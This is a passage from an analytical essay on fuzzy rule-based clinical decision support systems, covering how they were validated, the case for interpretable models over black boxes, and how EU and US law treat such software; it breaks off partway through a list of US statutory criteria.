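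Later experiments with other tasks have not found a large benefit either. Participants in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) predicted the demand for hired bikes. Those who could see how the model worked made slightly smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Control over the prediction made a larger difference, with an average error of 128 for people who could not change the model's predictions, 110 for those who could adjust them by 50, and 100 for those who could use them freely.

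Rules can also make people more confident in their decisions, which is useful only if the decisions are good. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants who perceived the model as highly accurate reported an average confidence of 4.07 after seeing rules and 3.61 after seeing which features had mattered most.

An explanation may improve decisions for reasons that have little to do with its content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with help from an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. The random highlights may have made people read more carefully. If a ward's decisions improved after it introduced rule traces, the cause might also be more careful reading, and only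 a comparison with uninformative traces could rule that out.

### Fuzzy rules against crisp rules

No experiment appears to have compared how well people make real decisions with fuzzy rules and with crisp ones. The available comparisons concern the rules themselves. In an example from *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025), three fuzzy rules assign cases to three classes with the same boundaries as six crisp rules. The fuzzy version gives the reader fewer rules to read, but where several of them fire, the reader also has to judge which one fires most strongly.

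Cutting the invented system's terms where their curves cross produces a crisp version, in which a breathing rate is Raised from 17.5 to 22.5 and High above that, and saturation is Low below 92.5. For the patient with a rate of 22 and a saturation of 93, only one crisp rule applies, and the risk is Medium. A nurse can predict this without arithmetic, whereas the fuzzy version fires four rules and returns 5.38. But if the rate rises to 22.6, the crisp risk jumps to High, while the fuzzy score only moves to 5.65 and its trace shows that the patient was already near the boundary. Crisp rules should therefore be easier to predict, while fuzzy rules might lead to better decisions about borderline patients.

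An experiment could test both expectations by giving some nurses the fuzzy rules and others the crisp ones for the same patients. It would need borderline cases, planted errors such as a missing rule, and a group that saw meaningless traces. The researchers would also have to decide what to show the fuzzy group. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) points out that the literature rarely discusses this choice, and that membership functions could overload users with technical detail.

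Leaving the curves out also has a drawback, because it hides errors in them. A nurse who saw only the printed rules could not spot the badly drawn partition in which "Low" saturation applied fully up to 97%. A crisp version would have to include the threshold in the printed rule, "if saturation is below 98.5", which the nurse would probably question at once.

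## Mamdani systems in medicine and safety, and how they were tested

Most of the experiments on readers involved low-stakes tasks, such as guessing the price of an apartment. Researchers have built Mamdani systems for transplant wards, operating rooms, factories and roads, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Papers on these systems often report high accuracy, but they measure it with very different tests.

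A developer can compare a system's output with expert opinion or with a fact such as a biopsy result. If the experts helped write the rules, their agreement shows only that the program reproduces their judgement. Internal validation uses cases from the same source as the data used to build the system, usually one hospital, while external validation uses cases from elsewhere, where patients, equipment and clinical practices may differ. Finding out whether doctors make better decisions with the system than without it requires a trial.

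### Rules agreed with doctors

Kidney transplant patients take drugs that stop the body rejecting the new organ, but these drugs can also damage it. *Fuzzy logic–based clinical decision support system for the evaluation of renal function* (Improta, Mazzella and colleagues, 2019) describes four small Mamdani systems built to help doctors at the Federico II University Hospital in Naples adjust the doses. Two estimate proteinuria, the amount of protein lost in the urine, which rises with kidney damage. The other two estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, which falls with kidney damage. Each system takes two inputs, blood sugar, with three terms, and a measure of one drug, with five.

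| Drug input | Output | Rules | Combinations covered, out of 15 | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirolimus level in the blood | Proteinuria | 8 | 8 | 57 of 63 |
| Cyclosporine dose | GFR | 7 | 7 | 94 of 102 |
| Cut in ACE inhibitor dose | Proteinuria | 8 | 10 | 65 of 70 |
| Increase in ACE inhibitor dose | GFR | 9 | 9 | 99 of 107 |

Sirolimus and cyclosporine prevent rejection. ACE inhibitors treat high blood pressure and also reduce proteinuria, but they can lower the GFR.

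The researchers derived the rules from the records of one group of patients and agreed on them with the hospital's kidney doctors. They then tested the systems on other patients from the same hospital. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell in the same band, such as 150 to 500 milligrams of protein a day, as the laboratory result. The laboratory result is a better standard than the opinion of the doctors who had approved the rules.

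Improta and colleagues did not compare their systems with another method, but the cyclosporine group's data allow a crude baseline. Measured GFR in that group averaged 66, with a standard deviation of 16. If the values followed a bell curve, about 58% of them would lie between 60 and 90, so a program that gave that band for every patient would be right for about 58% of them. The fuzzy system was right for 92%. However, the researchers had left out patients whose health depended strongly on factors outside the systems, and a doctor cannot always tell in advance who those patients are.

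Across the whole cyclosporine group, the estimated GFR averaged 72.6, well above the measured 66, so the system overestimated kidney function on average. The paper nevertheless suggests that the errors lean towards caution, giving the example of a patient with an estimated GFR of 43 and a measured one of 51. Improta and colleagues consider the systems suitable for clinical practice but do not report any use there.

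*A Fuzzy Inference System for the Assessment of Indoor Air Quality* (Colella, Valente and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that warns staff when conditions in an operating room raise the risk of infection. Three of its inputs have four terms each: the number of particles in the air, the correctness of staff routes, and the time the patient waits outside the sterile area. Temperature and humidity have three terms each. A full grid therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 rules, and the output of each rule is one of 14 risk groups, numbered 0 to 13. The team based the rules on safety and hygiene guidelines for operating departments.

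Checking 576 rules one at a time is impractical, but it may also be unnecessary. Each term has a name such as "High3" or "Low2". In all four rules that the paper prints, the numbers in these names add up to the number of the risk group. For example, three inputs at High3, one at High2 and one at Normal0 give risk group 11. If the remaining rules follow the same pattern, the whole rule base is equivalent to a points score that would fit on a card.

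Colella and colleagues tested the system on two sets of readings to see whether the risk rose as conditions got worse. It rose from 4.0 to more than 6. Adding up the points from the published ranges gives about 2 for the first case and 7 for the second. Only the second fits the reported result, so either some unpublished rules break the pattern or the program's curves differ from the published ones.

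The terms for particles are also oddly scaled. The limit for the cleanest rooms is 3,520 particles per cubic metre, and High3 applies fully from 3,700, so a room 5% over the limit gets the same term as a room at a hundred times the limit.

Colella and colleagues write that the system returns risk values "with extreme precision", but they did not compare those values with infections. They acknowledge this and argue that a clinical study would be unethical. Deliberately exposing patients to contaminated air would be unethical, but a hospital could record the scores during ordinary operations and later check which patients developed infections, without adding to anyone's risk.

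### Rules learned from patient records

Hernández-Julio, Prieto-Guevara and colleagues (2019), in *Framework for the Development of Data-Driven Mamdani-Type Fuzzy Clinical Decision Support Systems*, set out a simple way to learn a rule base without an expert:

1. Count the distinct values of each variable. This is the largest number of terms it may have. If the count is above 20, take its square root instead.
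2. Group similar values into clusters. Each cluster becomes a term, whose curve is at its full height from the lowest value in the cluster to the highest.
3. Replace each patient's readings with the numbers of their clusters.
4. Delete repeated rows. Each remaining row is a rule.
5. Repeat with different inputs and different random splits of the data, and look for the combination that performs best.

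One of their datasets records whether each of 80 pregnant women had a caesarean section, along with five inputs such as age and blood pressure. A row with the cluster numbers 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and the outcome 2 becomes the rule "If input 1 is MF1, input 2 is MF2, input 3 is MF3, input 4 is MF2 and input 5 is MF1, then the output is MF2." The procedure is easy to follow, but a doctor could not read the rule until someone decided what each "MF" means.

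The method produced 74 rules for these 80 women, almost one rule per patient. Such a rule base mostly stores old cases and is of little use for a new patient who resembles none of them.

The number of rules also casts doubt on the reported accuracy of 95%. Hernández-Julio and colleagues describe training on 70% of the records, which would be 56 women. Each woman supplies at most one rule, so the 74 rules must have drawn on some of the test cases as well. The accuracy also seems to have been calculated on the whole dataset of 80 women, since 95% is exactly 76 out of 80.

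Checcucci, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-Learning-Based Tool to Predict Target Prostate Biopsy Outcomes*, were stricter about keeping test patients separate. Their tool helps to decide whether a man with suspected prostate cancer should have a biopsy. It has six inputs:

- the density of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate cancer
- the result of a physical examination
- previous biopsies
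- the number of suspicious areas on an MRI scan
- their location
- the PI-RADS score, a radiologist's rating of how suspicious the scan looks

A program sorted 1,448 past patients into groups with similar characteristics, then looked for combinations of values that recurred within a group. It kept a combination as a rule only if most of the matching patients had the same biopsy result. This gave 29 rules, 21 for a negative result and eight for a positive one. Checcucci and colleagues call the system simply a fuzzy inference system, but it is Mamdani in form, because the conclusions "negative" and "positive" are triangular fuzzy sets and a defuzzification step turns the output into a number.

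No rule applied to 521 of the 1,448 patients, more than a third. For these patients, the researchers used a support vector machine, a standard classifier that here separates the two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. The rules were right for about three-quarters of the patients they classified, and the support vector machine was right for about 58% of the rest.

The test used 181 later patients at the same hospital, all of whom had a biopsy. The table shows what would have happened if doctors had followed each method.

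| Method | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Unnecessary biopsies avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for everyone | 119 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules and support vector machine | 108 | 11 | 17 |
| PI-RADS score alone | 98 | 21 | 25 |
| Logistic regression | 93 | 26 | 28 |

Checcucci and colleagues conclude that the tool could have avoided 28 biopsies, or 15%, but 11 of those 28 men had cancer, five of them above the lowest grade. The results table lists the tool's sensitivity, the share of cancers it found, as 92.1%. In the abstract, that figure appears as the specificity, the share of men without cancer whom the tool correctly cleared. The specificity was 38.2% on the training data and 27.4% on the later patients.

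The comparison with logistic regression depends heavily on the threshold each method uses to classify a patient as positive. Logistic regression was slightly better at ranking the training patients by risk, and with a lower threshold it would also have missed fewer cancers. Still, this test was fairer than the others because it used a real outcome, included later patients and compared several methods. The researchers call for external validation before anyone draws firm conclusions.

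### Factories, mines and motorways

Outside hospitals, researchers have used Mamdani systems to estimate workers' risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and joint problems. *Fuzzy Logic Approaches for Causal Inference in Health Care* (Jamett, Melendez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies and includes three such systems. Malakoutikhah and colleagues built one for a steel factory in Iran in 2021. The review reports a correlation of 0.24 as that system's main result and lists no comparison with another method. If that is the correlation between estimated risk and actual disorders, the system accounted for only about 6% of the variation in disorders between workers.

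A 2024 system by Sakinala and colleagues, for operators of underground mining machinery, had fewer than 100 cases and a main result of P = 0.19, which researchers would not normally consider statistically significant. The review found no performance figure for the remaining system, in an iron ore mine. The rules about posture and workload are easy to read, but these results give a safety manager little reason to rely on them.

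*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses a Mamdani system to limit the risk a self-driving car may take when it joins a motorway. The inputs are the traffic density and a risk level whose terms include "conservative" and "neutral". In a worked example, a density of 0.57 and a risk level of 45% make the limit Small to degree 0.25, Medium to degree 0.35 and Large to degree 0.65. Defuzzification combines these degrees into a single limit of 0.0595.

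The rules set only the limit, and a program trained by trial and error does the driving, so a low crash rate could be due to either part. To test the rules themselves, researchers would have to run the same driving program with a fixed limit and compare the results.

### A test in a working clinic

In a prospective study, researchers decide how to judge a system before the patients arrive, which prevents them from picking convenient cases afterwards. *Clinical decision support system using hierarchical fuzzy diagnosis model* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one from a headache clinic in Beijing. The system's rules output numbers (2 for migraine, 1 for probable migraine and 0 for anything else), so it is a Takagi–Sugeno system, but the same test would work for a Mamdani system.

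The official criteria for migraine require at least five attacks. One woman had had only four, though her other symptoms pointed to migraine. With exact thresholds she met none of the criteria. In the fuzzy system, the rules for the three conclusions fired at 0.25, 0.75 and 0.33, which gives

(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.33 × 0) / (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.33) = 0.94.

This is close to 1, so the system's diagnosis was probable migraine, and the specialists agreed.

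Yin and colleagues first tried the system on 325 old records. It matched the specialists' diagnosis in 310 cases (95%), compared with 293 for an earlier system with exact thresholds. They then tested it on 380 new patients. A neurologist interviewed each patient and entered the symptoms, and three specialists made their own diagnoses on the same day without seeing the system's. The system agreed with the majority of the specialists in 344 cases (91%).

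The researchers did not run the system with exact thresholds on the new patients, so the evidence that fuzzy boundaries work better comes only from the old records. They designed the system for general practitioners and junior doctors, who may take a less thorough history than a neurologist in a headache clinic.

The program's explanation also has a gap. A doctor who wonders about a diagnosis can press a button to see the official diagnostic criteria, but the woman with four attacks did not meet those criteria. To understand the program's answer, the doctor would need to see the fuzzy rules and their firing strengths.

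### Comparisons, users and trials

The weaknesses of these tests are common in the field. Eight of the studies that Jamett and colleagues reviewed used Mamdani-type systems, and none of those eight compared its system directly with another kind of model. The reviewers also assessed the risk of bias in 17 studies of prediction models, which included all kinds of fuzzy systems, and rated nine as high risk, eight as moderate and none as low. The review covers only studies that dealt at least implicitly with causes or interventions, so ordinary diagnostic systems may do better or worse.

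Claims of transparency are tested even less. Checcucci and colleagues argue that people without technical training can easily understand 29 rules with six familiar inputs. Improta and colleagues call their coloured charts easy to read. Neither team reports asking a doctor to predict an output or find a mistake. Radiologists did rate the lung-disease classifier's explanations, but only for clarity.

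Even an accurate and readable system may not help patients. Haynes and Wilczynski (2010), in *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance*, describe plans to review randomised trials of decision support in six areas of care, including drug dosing and the management of chronic disease. Such trials measure what doctors do and what happens to their patients. A trial of the transplant systems could give the estimates to some doctors and not to others, then compare how many kidneys failed in each group.

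### Finding a wrong rule

The transplant systems are small enough to show how a doctor could use a rule trace. This decision table contains the rules for patients whose ACE inhibitor dose the doctor has cut. The scale for the cut runs from 0 (no cut) to 4 (the largest possible). The entries are levels of proteinuria, which run from Good through Sufficient, Altered and Alarm to Danger. A dash means there is no rule.

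| Cut in dose | Blood sugar Good | Blood sugar Alarm | Blood sugar Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | – | – |
| 1 | Sufficient | Altered | Alarm |
| 2 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| 3 | Altered | Alarm | – |
| 4 | – | – | Danger |

Suppose a diabetic patient with blood sugar in the Danger range has had a cut of 2 in ACE inhibitors. The trace would contain one line: "Cut is 2, so proteinuria is Sufficient." A kidney doctor might notice that blood sugar is missing and look up the neighbouring rules. With a cut of 1, the same patient would get Alarm. ACE inhibitors reduce proteinuria, so a larger cut should not lead to a better result, and at least one of the two rules looks wrong. The doctor could limit the rule for a cut of 2 to patients with good blood sugar and write new rules for the rest.

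The system's 93% accuracy does not reveal this problem, and Improta and colleagues do not mention it. Their system for dose increases has a similar problem. For patients with good blood sugar, it predicts a lower GFR after an increase of 3 than after an increase of 4.

The doctor could not learn from the trace why the suspicious rule is there. The researchers derived the rules partly from patient records, and doctors may have made larger cuts mainly in patients whose kidneys were doing well. If so, the rule could be correct about past patients and still mislead a doctor who wants to know what a cut will do. It is easy to mistake an association like this for an effect, and 29 of the 37 studies in Jamett and colleagues' review only predicted outcomes or found associations, without stating or testing what caused what.

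A trace also lists only the rules that fired, so it would not show the five empty cells in the table or the effect of anything outside the rules. Improta and colleagues note that a patient's sex affects the response to treatment and that some patients do not take their drugs as prescribed, but neither sex nor adherence is an input.

Errors can also enter before any rule fires. Shoaip, El-Sappagh and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic fuzzy rule-based inference system using fuzzy inference with semantic reasoning*, give the example of a rule for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that includes the symptom "confused". If a doctor enters "anxious" or "fearful" instead, the rule does not match the symptom, and the trace would look the same as the trace for someone with no such symptom. The researchers propose having the program treat words with related meanings as similar, though whether an anxious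 patient should count as confused is a medical question.

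## The argument for readable rule bases in high-stakes decisions

The kidney doctor who finds a suspicious rule in a decision table is doing what supporters of readable rules hope for. The doctor can see how the system reaches its estimate, knows enough medicine to doubt one step, and can have that step changed. To turn such cases into a general reason for choosing a rule base over a more accurate black-box model, a supporter needs five premises:

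1. Whoever answers for a high-stakes decision must be able to check advice before acting on it.
2. Checking needs the system's actual grounds, which an after-the-fact explanation can misstate.
3. A Mamdani rule base shows those grounds in the expert's own terms.
4. Experts who see the grounds catch errors.
5. The errors they catch outweigh any loss of accuracy.

All five must hold for the same system and the same users, so the argument may succeed for a transplant clinic but fail for an emergency ward.

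### Checking advice or testing it

A doctor who orders an unnecessary operation cannot defend it by saying that the computer recommended it. A doctor who cannot check each recommendation can only follow all of them or ignore all of them.

A serious objection to the case for readable rules is that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure of the mechanism. They can answer for these prescriptions because trials and experience have established what the drugs do. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, and trials later proved them wrong. On this view, a doctor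 should judge a program as they would a drug, by how well it has performed in patients like the one being treated.

Some critics go further and argue that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy harms patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report this charge, though they defend interpretable systems in medicine.

The objection succeeds against the claim that nobody may responsibly use a system they can't inspect, but it does less to show that checking individual cases is pointless. If a trial finds a program right in 92% of cases, the doctor still can't tell from that result whether today's patient is among the other 8%. The doctor may also have information that the program lacks. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings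 that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The estimate leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. They could learn it from a list of the program's inputs, which is much less than a readable rule base, but not from a figure for average accuracy.

In a review of this debate, Blackman reaches a similar middle position, finding a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

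The comparison with aspirin also fits most Mamdani systems poorly, because aspirin had a long record of use, whereas few fuzzy systems built for hospitals have been tested outside the hospital that produced them. A doctor who uses one has neither a trial nor a track record to rely on, so being able to check its advice is more important.

### Explanations that give the wrong reason

Rudin's first argument against after-the-fact explanations is that they must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and the doctor can't tell which 100.

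An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still compute them differently from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. If so, a formula containing race could reproduce the scores fairly well even though COMPAS does not use race. Because COMPAS is secret, outsiders cannot inspect it to settle the dispute.

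The same thing could happen on a ward. Suppose a black-box model gives a patient a high risk score because the oxygen reading is low, but the explanation attributes the score to fast breathing, which usually accompanies low oxygen. The nurse confirms that the patient is breathing fast and accepts the score. But the oxygen reading is low because the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, and the nurse had no reason to check it because the explanation attributed the score to breathing.

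Other explanations contain too little detail to be wrong. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a neural network. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph, one for the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it contains a flute. The maps look almost identical because they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

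Defenders of these methods accept that they approximate. According to a summary in *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can still improve users' working understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The standard then becomes whether an explanation leads to better decisions, which is arguably what patients care about, rather than whether it is faithful.

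The experiments described earlier give that defence limited support. Even people who had worked out an AI system's rule predicted its decisions less reliably after partly incorrect explanations, so the errors that defenders tolerate seemed to matter. In the experiment on deceptive texts, meaningless highlights also improved decisions. Neither experiment tested doctors with patients.

Someone can also agree with Rudin that explanations are weak and still keep the black box. In a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues stress that the opaque function "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions" whatever explanation accompanies it. A hospital that accepts this could drop the explanation and rely on trials of the black box. Rudin's criticism therefore supports readable models only for people who already think case-by-case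 checking is necessary.

The premise is also too strong, because people can sometimes check advice without knowing its grounds. A nurse can assess the patient before looking at the score and then compare the two, much as a doctor seeks a second opinion without asking how the colleague reached it. This works only where the nurse could have judged the case alone, which is not possible when the system uses more data than a person can take in, such as the measurements on tens of thousands of cells in the lymphoma study.

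### What a rule base does and does not show

A rule trace is a record of the computation, so it cannot be a false account of it. The nurse with the slipped sensor would see "saturation Low" in the trace and could check the clip.

A faithful trace is also in the expert's own terms only if the terms, inputs and intermediate variables mean what a clinician takes them to mean, and many published systems fail to meet these conditions. The lung-disease classifier, which uses six unexplained features, and the shipbreaking model, which labels a large ship small, both produce traces that are faithful but misleading. The final score can also depart from the rules, because the centroid can lower it as a patient gets worse even though no rule does so.

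A trace shows which rules produced the score, but it also gives no reason to believe them, and experts usually want one. A doctor who doubts a colleague's advice can ask what it is based on and may hear about a study, a guideline or a patient who did badly. The nurse who asks why a raised breathing rate with low saturation means high risk will find no justification for rule 5. A designer could provide one by attaching a short record to each rule, listing who agreed on it, when they did so, which guideline they relied on, how many past patients matched it and what happened to those patients. Such records would have made it much easier to decide whether the odd rule in the transplant system was a mistake.

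This part of the argument applies to other readable models as well as fuzzy rules. In Rudin's main example of a readable alternative to COMPAS, the CORELS algorithm produced three if-then rules with exact thresholds, using only age and the number of past crimes. The rules predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Readers can also see how a points score or an additive model reaches its result. The argument therefore supports readable models in general, and preferring a Mamdani system among them requires a separate reason, such as better handling of borderline patients.

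### Who catches the errors, and when

The best evidence that readable models expose mistakes comes from the people who build them. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the results, correcting faults in the data and discovering false assumptions about how the data had arisen. In the end, the most accurate models were small and had meaningful inputs. Assilian repaired the steam engine controller in a similar way.

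A case from medicine shows how much the reader of a model needs to know about its subject. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change how asthma affected the prediction.

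However, the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care. The mistake was using this prediction to decide who needed that care. A doctor can notice this only by knowing what happens to asthma patients on arrival. Reading the model does not reveal their risk without intensive treatment, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without it. Readable rules may even encourage the mistake, because a rule that only describes past patients reads like a statement about what a treatment will do. The suspicious rule in the transplant system may be an example.

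In both cases the readers had time, data and a professional interest in finding faults, none of which a nurse has at three in the morning. In experiments with house prices, people who could see the formula were sometimes worse at correcting an obvious error. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, can lead people to follow bad advice or to fail to act because no advice prompted them. The FDA considers both errors more likely when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to weigh other information.

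Clinicians may not want to see the grounds for a system's output. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on within their usual routines, and their needs varied with their role. They learned about a system partly by experimenting with it. They also left trust and accountability largely to their institutions, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

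The sixteen interviewees cannot represent a whole profession, and the interviews concerned AI decision support in general. What people say they need may also differ from what would help them. Still, the findings suggest that a trace should give a nurse something to do, such as "Saturation is low: check the sensor, then repeat the reading", rather than technical information such as four firing strengths. They also show that a clinician who spots a wrong rule needs somebody to report it to and permission to depart from the advice in the meantime, neither of which a display can provide.

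Using fewer inputs prevents some errors, so no one has to catch them. Rudin notes that typing mistakes are common in COMPAS's long questionnaire and sometimes affect bail decisions. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With two entries, as in the invented system, it is 2%. A black box with only two inputs would have the same benefit.

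### The break-even sum

Whether the caught errors make up for lost accuracy is a matter of arithmetic, provided that somebody can supply the numbers. Let e be the share of a system's advice that is wrong, c the share of that wrong advice which the expert corrects, and f the share of correct advice which the expert wrongly overrules. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

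The term e(1 − c) covers the system errors the expert misses, and (1 − e)f covers the errors the expert adds. The formula assumes that correcting wrong advice always leads to the right decision.

Suppose a black box is wrong 8% of the time, and experts catch a tenth of its errors without overruling any correct advice. Then e = 0.08, c = 0.10 and f = 0, and the final error rate is 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072. In 1,000 decisions, the black box makes 80 errors and the experts correct eight, leaving 72.

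A readable model with an error rate of 10% makes 100 errors in the same 1,000 decisions. To reduce these to 72, the experts have to catch 28, so c must reach 0.28. But experts who can see the rules will sometimes disagree with a correct rule. If they overrule 2% of the 900 correct recommendations, they add 18 errors and have to catch 46 of the original 100 to get down to 72, so c must reach 0.46.

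The table gives the value of c that a readable model needs to match this black box.

| Readable model's error rate | No correct advice overruled | 2% overruled | 5% overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the readable model is exactly as accurate as the black box, yet experts still have to catch a third of its errors if seeing the rules leads them to overrule 2% of its correct advice. At an error rate of 0.10, the system gives nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so experts improve on its unaided performance only if c is more than nine times f. If they overrule more than 8% of the correct advice, the readable model does worse than the black box even if they catch every error.

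None of the medical systems described earlier has a measured value of c or f, so nobody can say which cell of the table they belong in. A hospital could find out by giving clinicians past cases with known outcomes, some with wrong advice, and counting how often they accept or overrule the advice. It would need many cases, because with only 50 wrong recommendations, an observed c of 0.28 could be off by about 12 percentage points either way from chance alone.

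The comparison also depends on how many of the black box's errors experts catch. If an after-the-fact explanation helped them catch a quarter of those errors instead of a tenth, the black box's final error rate would fall to 0.06, and the readable model would need c = 0.40 to match it, even if experts overruled none of its correct advice.

Two considerations favour readable rules more than the table suggests. The first is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that both models' own errors are missed emergencies, that wrongly overruling correct advice leads only to needless calls to a doctor, and that a missed emergency is five times as harmful as a needless call. With e = 0.10, c = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the readable model leaves 60 missed emergencies and 18 needless calls in 1,000 decisions, for a total harm of 60 × 5 + 18 = 318. The black box leaves 72 missed emergencies, for a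 total harm of 72 × 5 = 360. The readable model does less harm even though it produces more errors, 78 against 72. If wrongly overruling advice caused missed emergencies instead, the readable model would do more harm than the black box.

Reading can also reduce e itself. When a designer repairs a faulty rule before the system is used, every later patient benefits without the nurse having to notice anything. If a careful review reduced the readable model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.08, experts would need to catch only a tenth of the remaining errors, as long as they overruled no correct advice. Since the evidence for catching errors comes mostly from designers with time to study a model, this is the more believable way for readability to be worthwhile. It also puts the main burden on the safety officer who reviews the rule base, and much less on the nurse who reads the trace.

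### European law

The law may require a hospital to make a system understandable whether or not the benefits of readable rules outweigh their drawbacks. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Systems fall into that category mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices.

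| Article | What it provides | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system, stay aware of automation bias and override the output | Same as for Article 13 |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation | 2 August 2026, for Annex III uses only |

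The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates for Articles 13 and 14 in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices stay in the high-risk regime, with the August 2028 deadline. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

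Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a readable model. A developer could try to satisfy both with a black-box model, good instructions and an after-the-fact explanation.

Article 86 is closer to the concern behind the five premises. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces its wording, which entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation.

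The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally applies already, because *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application and makes no exception for Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure, and the provisions that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right therefore probably covers no systems until then. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so many patients will be unable to use it even after that.

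The first question is whether a Mamdani system counts as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which seems to cover six handwritten rules about breathing and oxygen. But AI techniques under the same recital include "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and the six rules seem to fit that description too.

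The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) leave open whether a rule-based system counts as AI. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which encoded doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms, as a prominent example of AI. But it excludes software that follows fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference, as well as classical heuristics that apply predefined rules, and it mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" in passing. The Commission rules out any automatic answer, and its guidelines do not bind the courts.

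The case for inclusion looks somewhat stronger for a medical Mamdani system because, like the Commission's example, it turns experts' encoded knowledge into a conclusion about a patient. The July 2026 regulation also supports inclusion. It adds a list of AI system types for the bodies that will assess high-risk products, and the list includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". This shows that lawmakers expect some of these systems to be high-risk AI, though the list doesn't specify which.

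A rule base learned from data is easier to classify under the Act, since machine learning is the Commission's leading example of an AI technique. Suppose a doctor writes the six rules of the invented system, and a program learns the same six from patient records. The two systems would give every patient the same score and the same trace, but the learned one would be closer to the legal definition, because the definition also covers how developers build a system. A developer who hopes to avoid the Act by writing rules by hand would be relying on a distinction that the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted.

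### The American test

US law comes closer to the first premise, because it asks directly whether a clinician can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the FDA's oversight of devices. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment.
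2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
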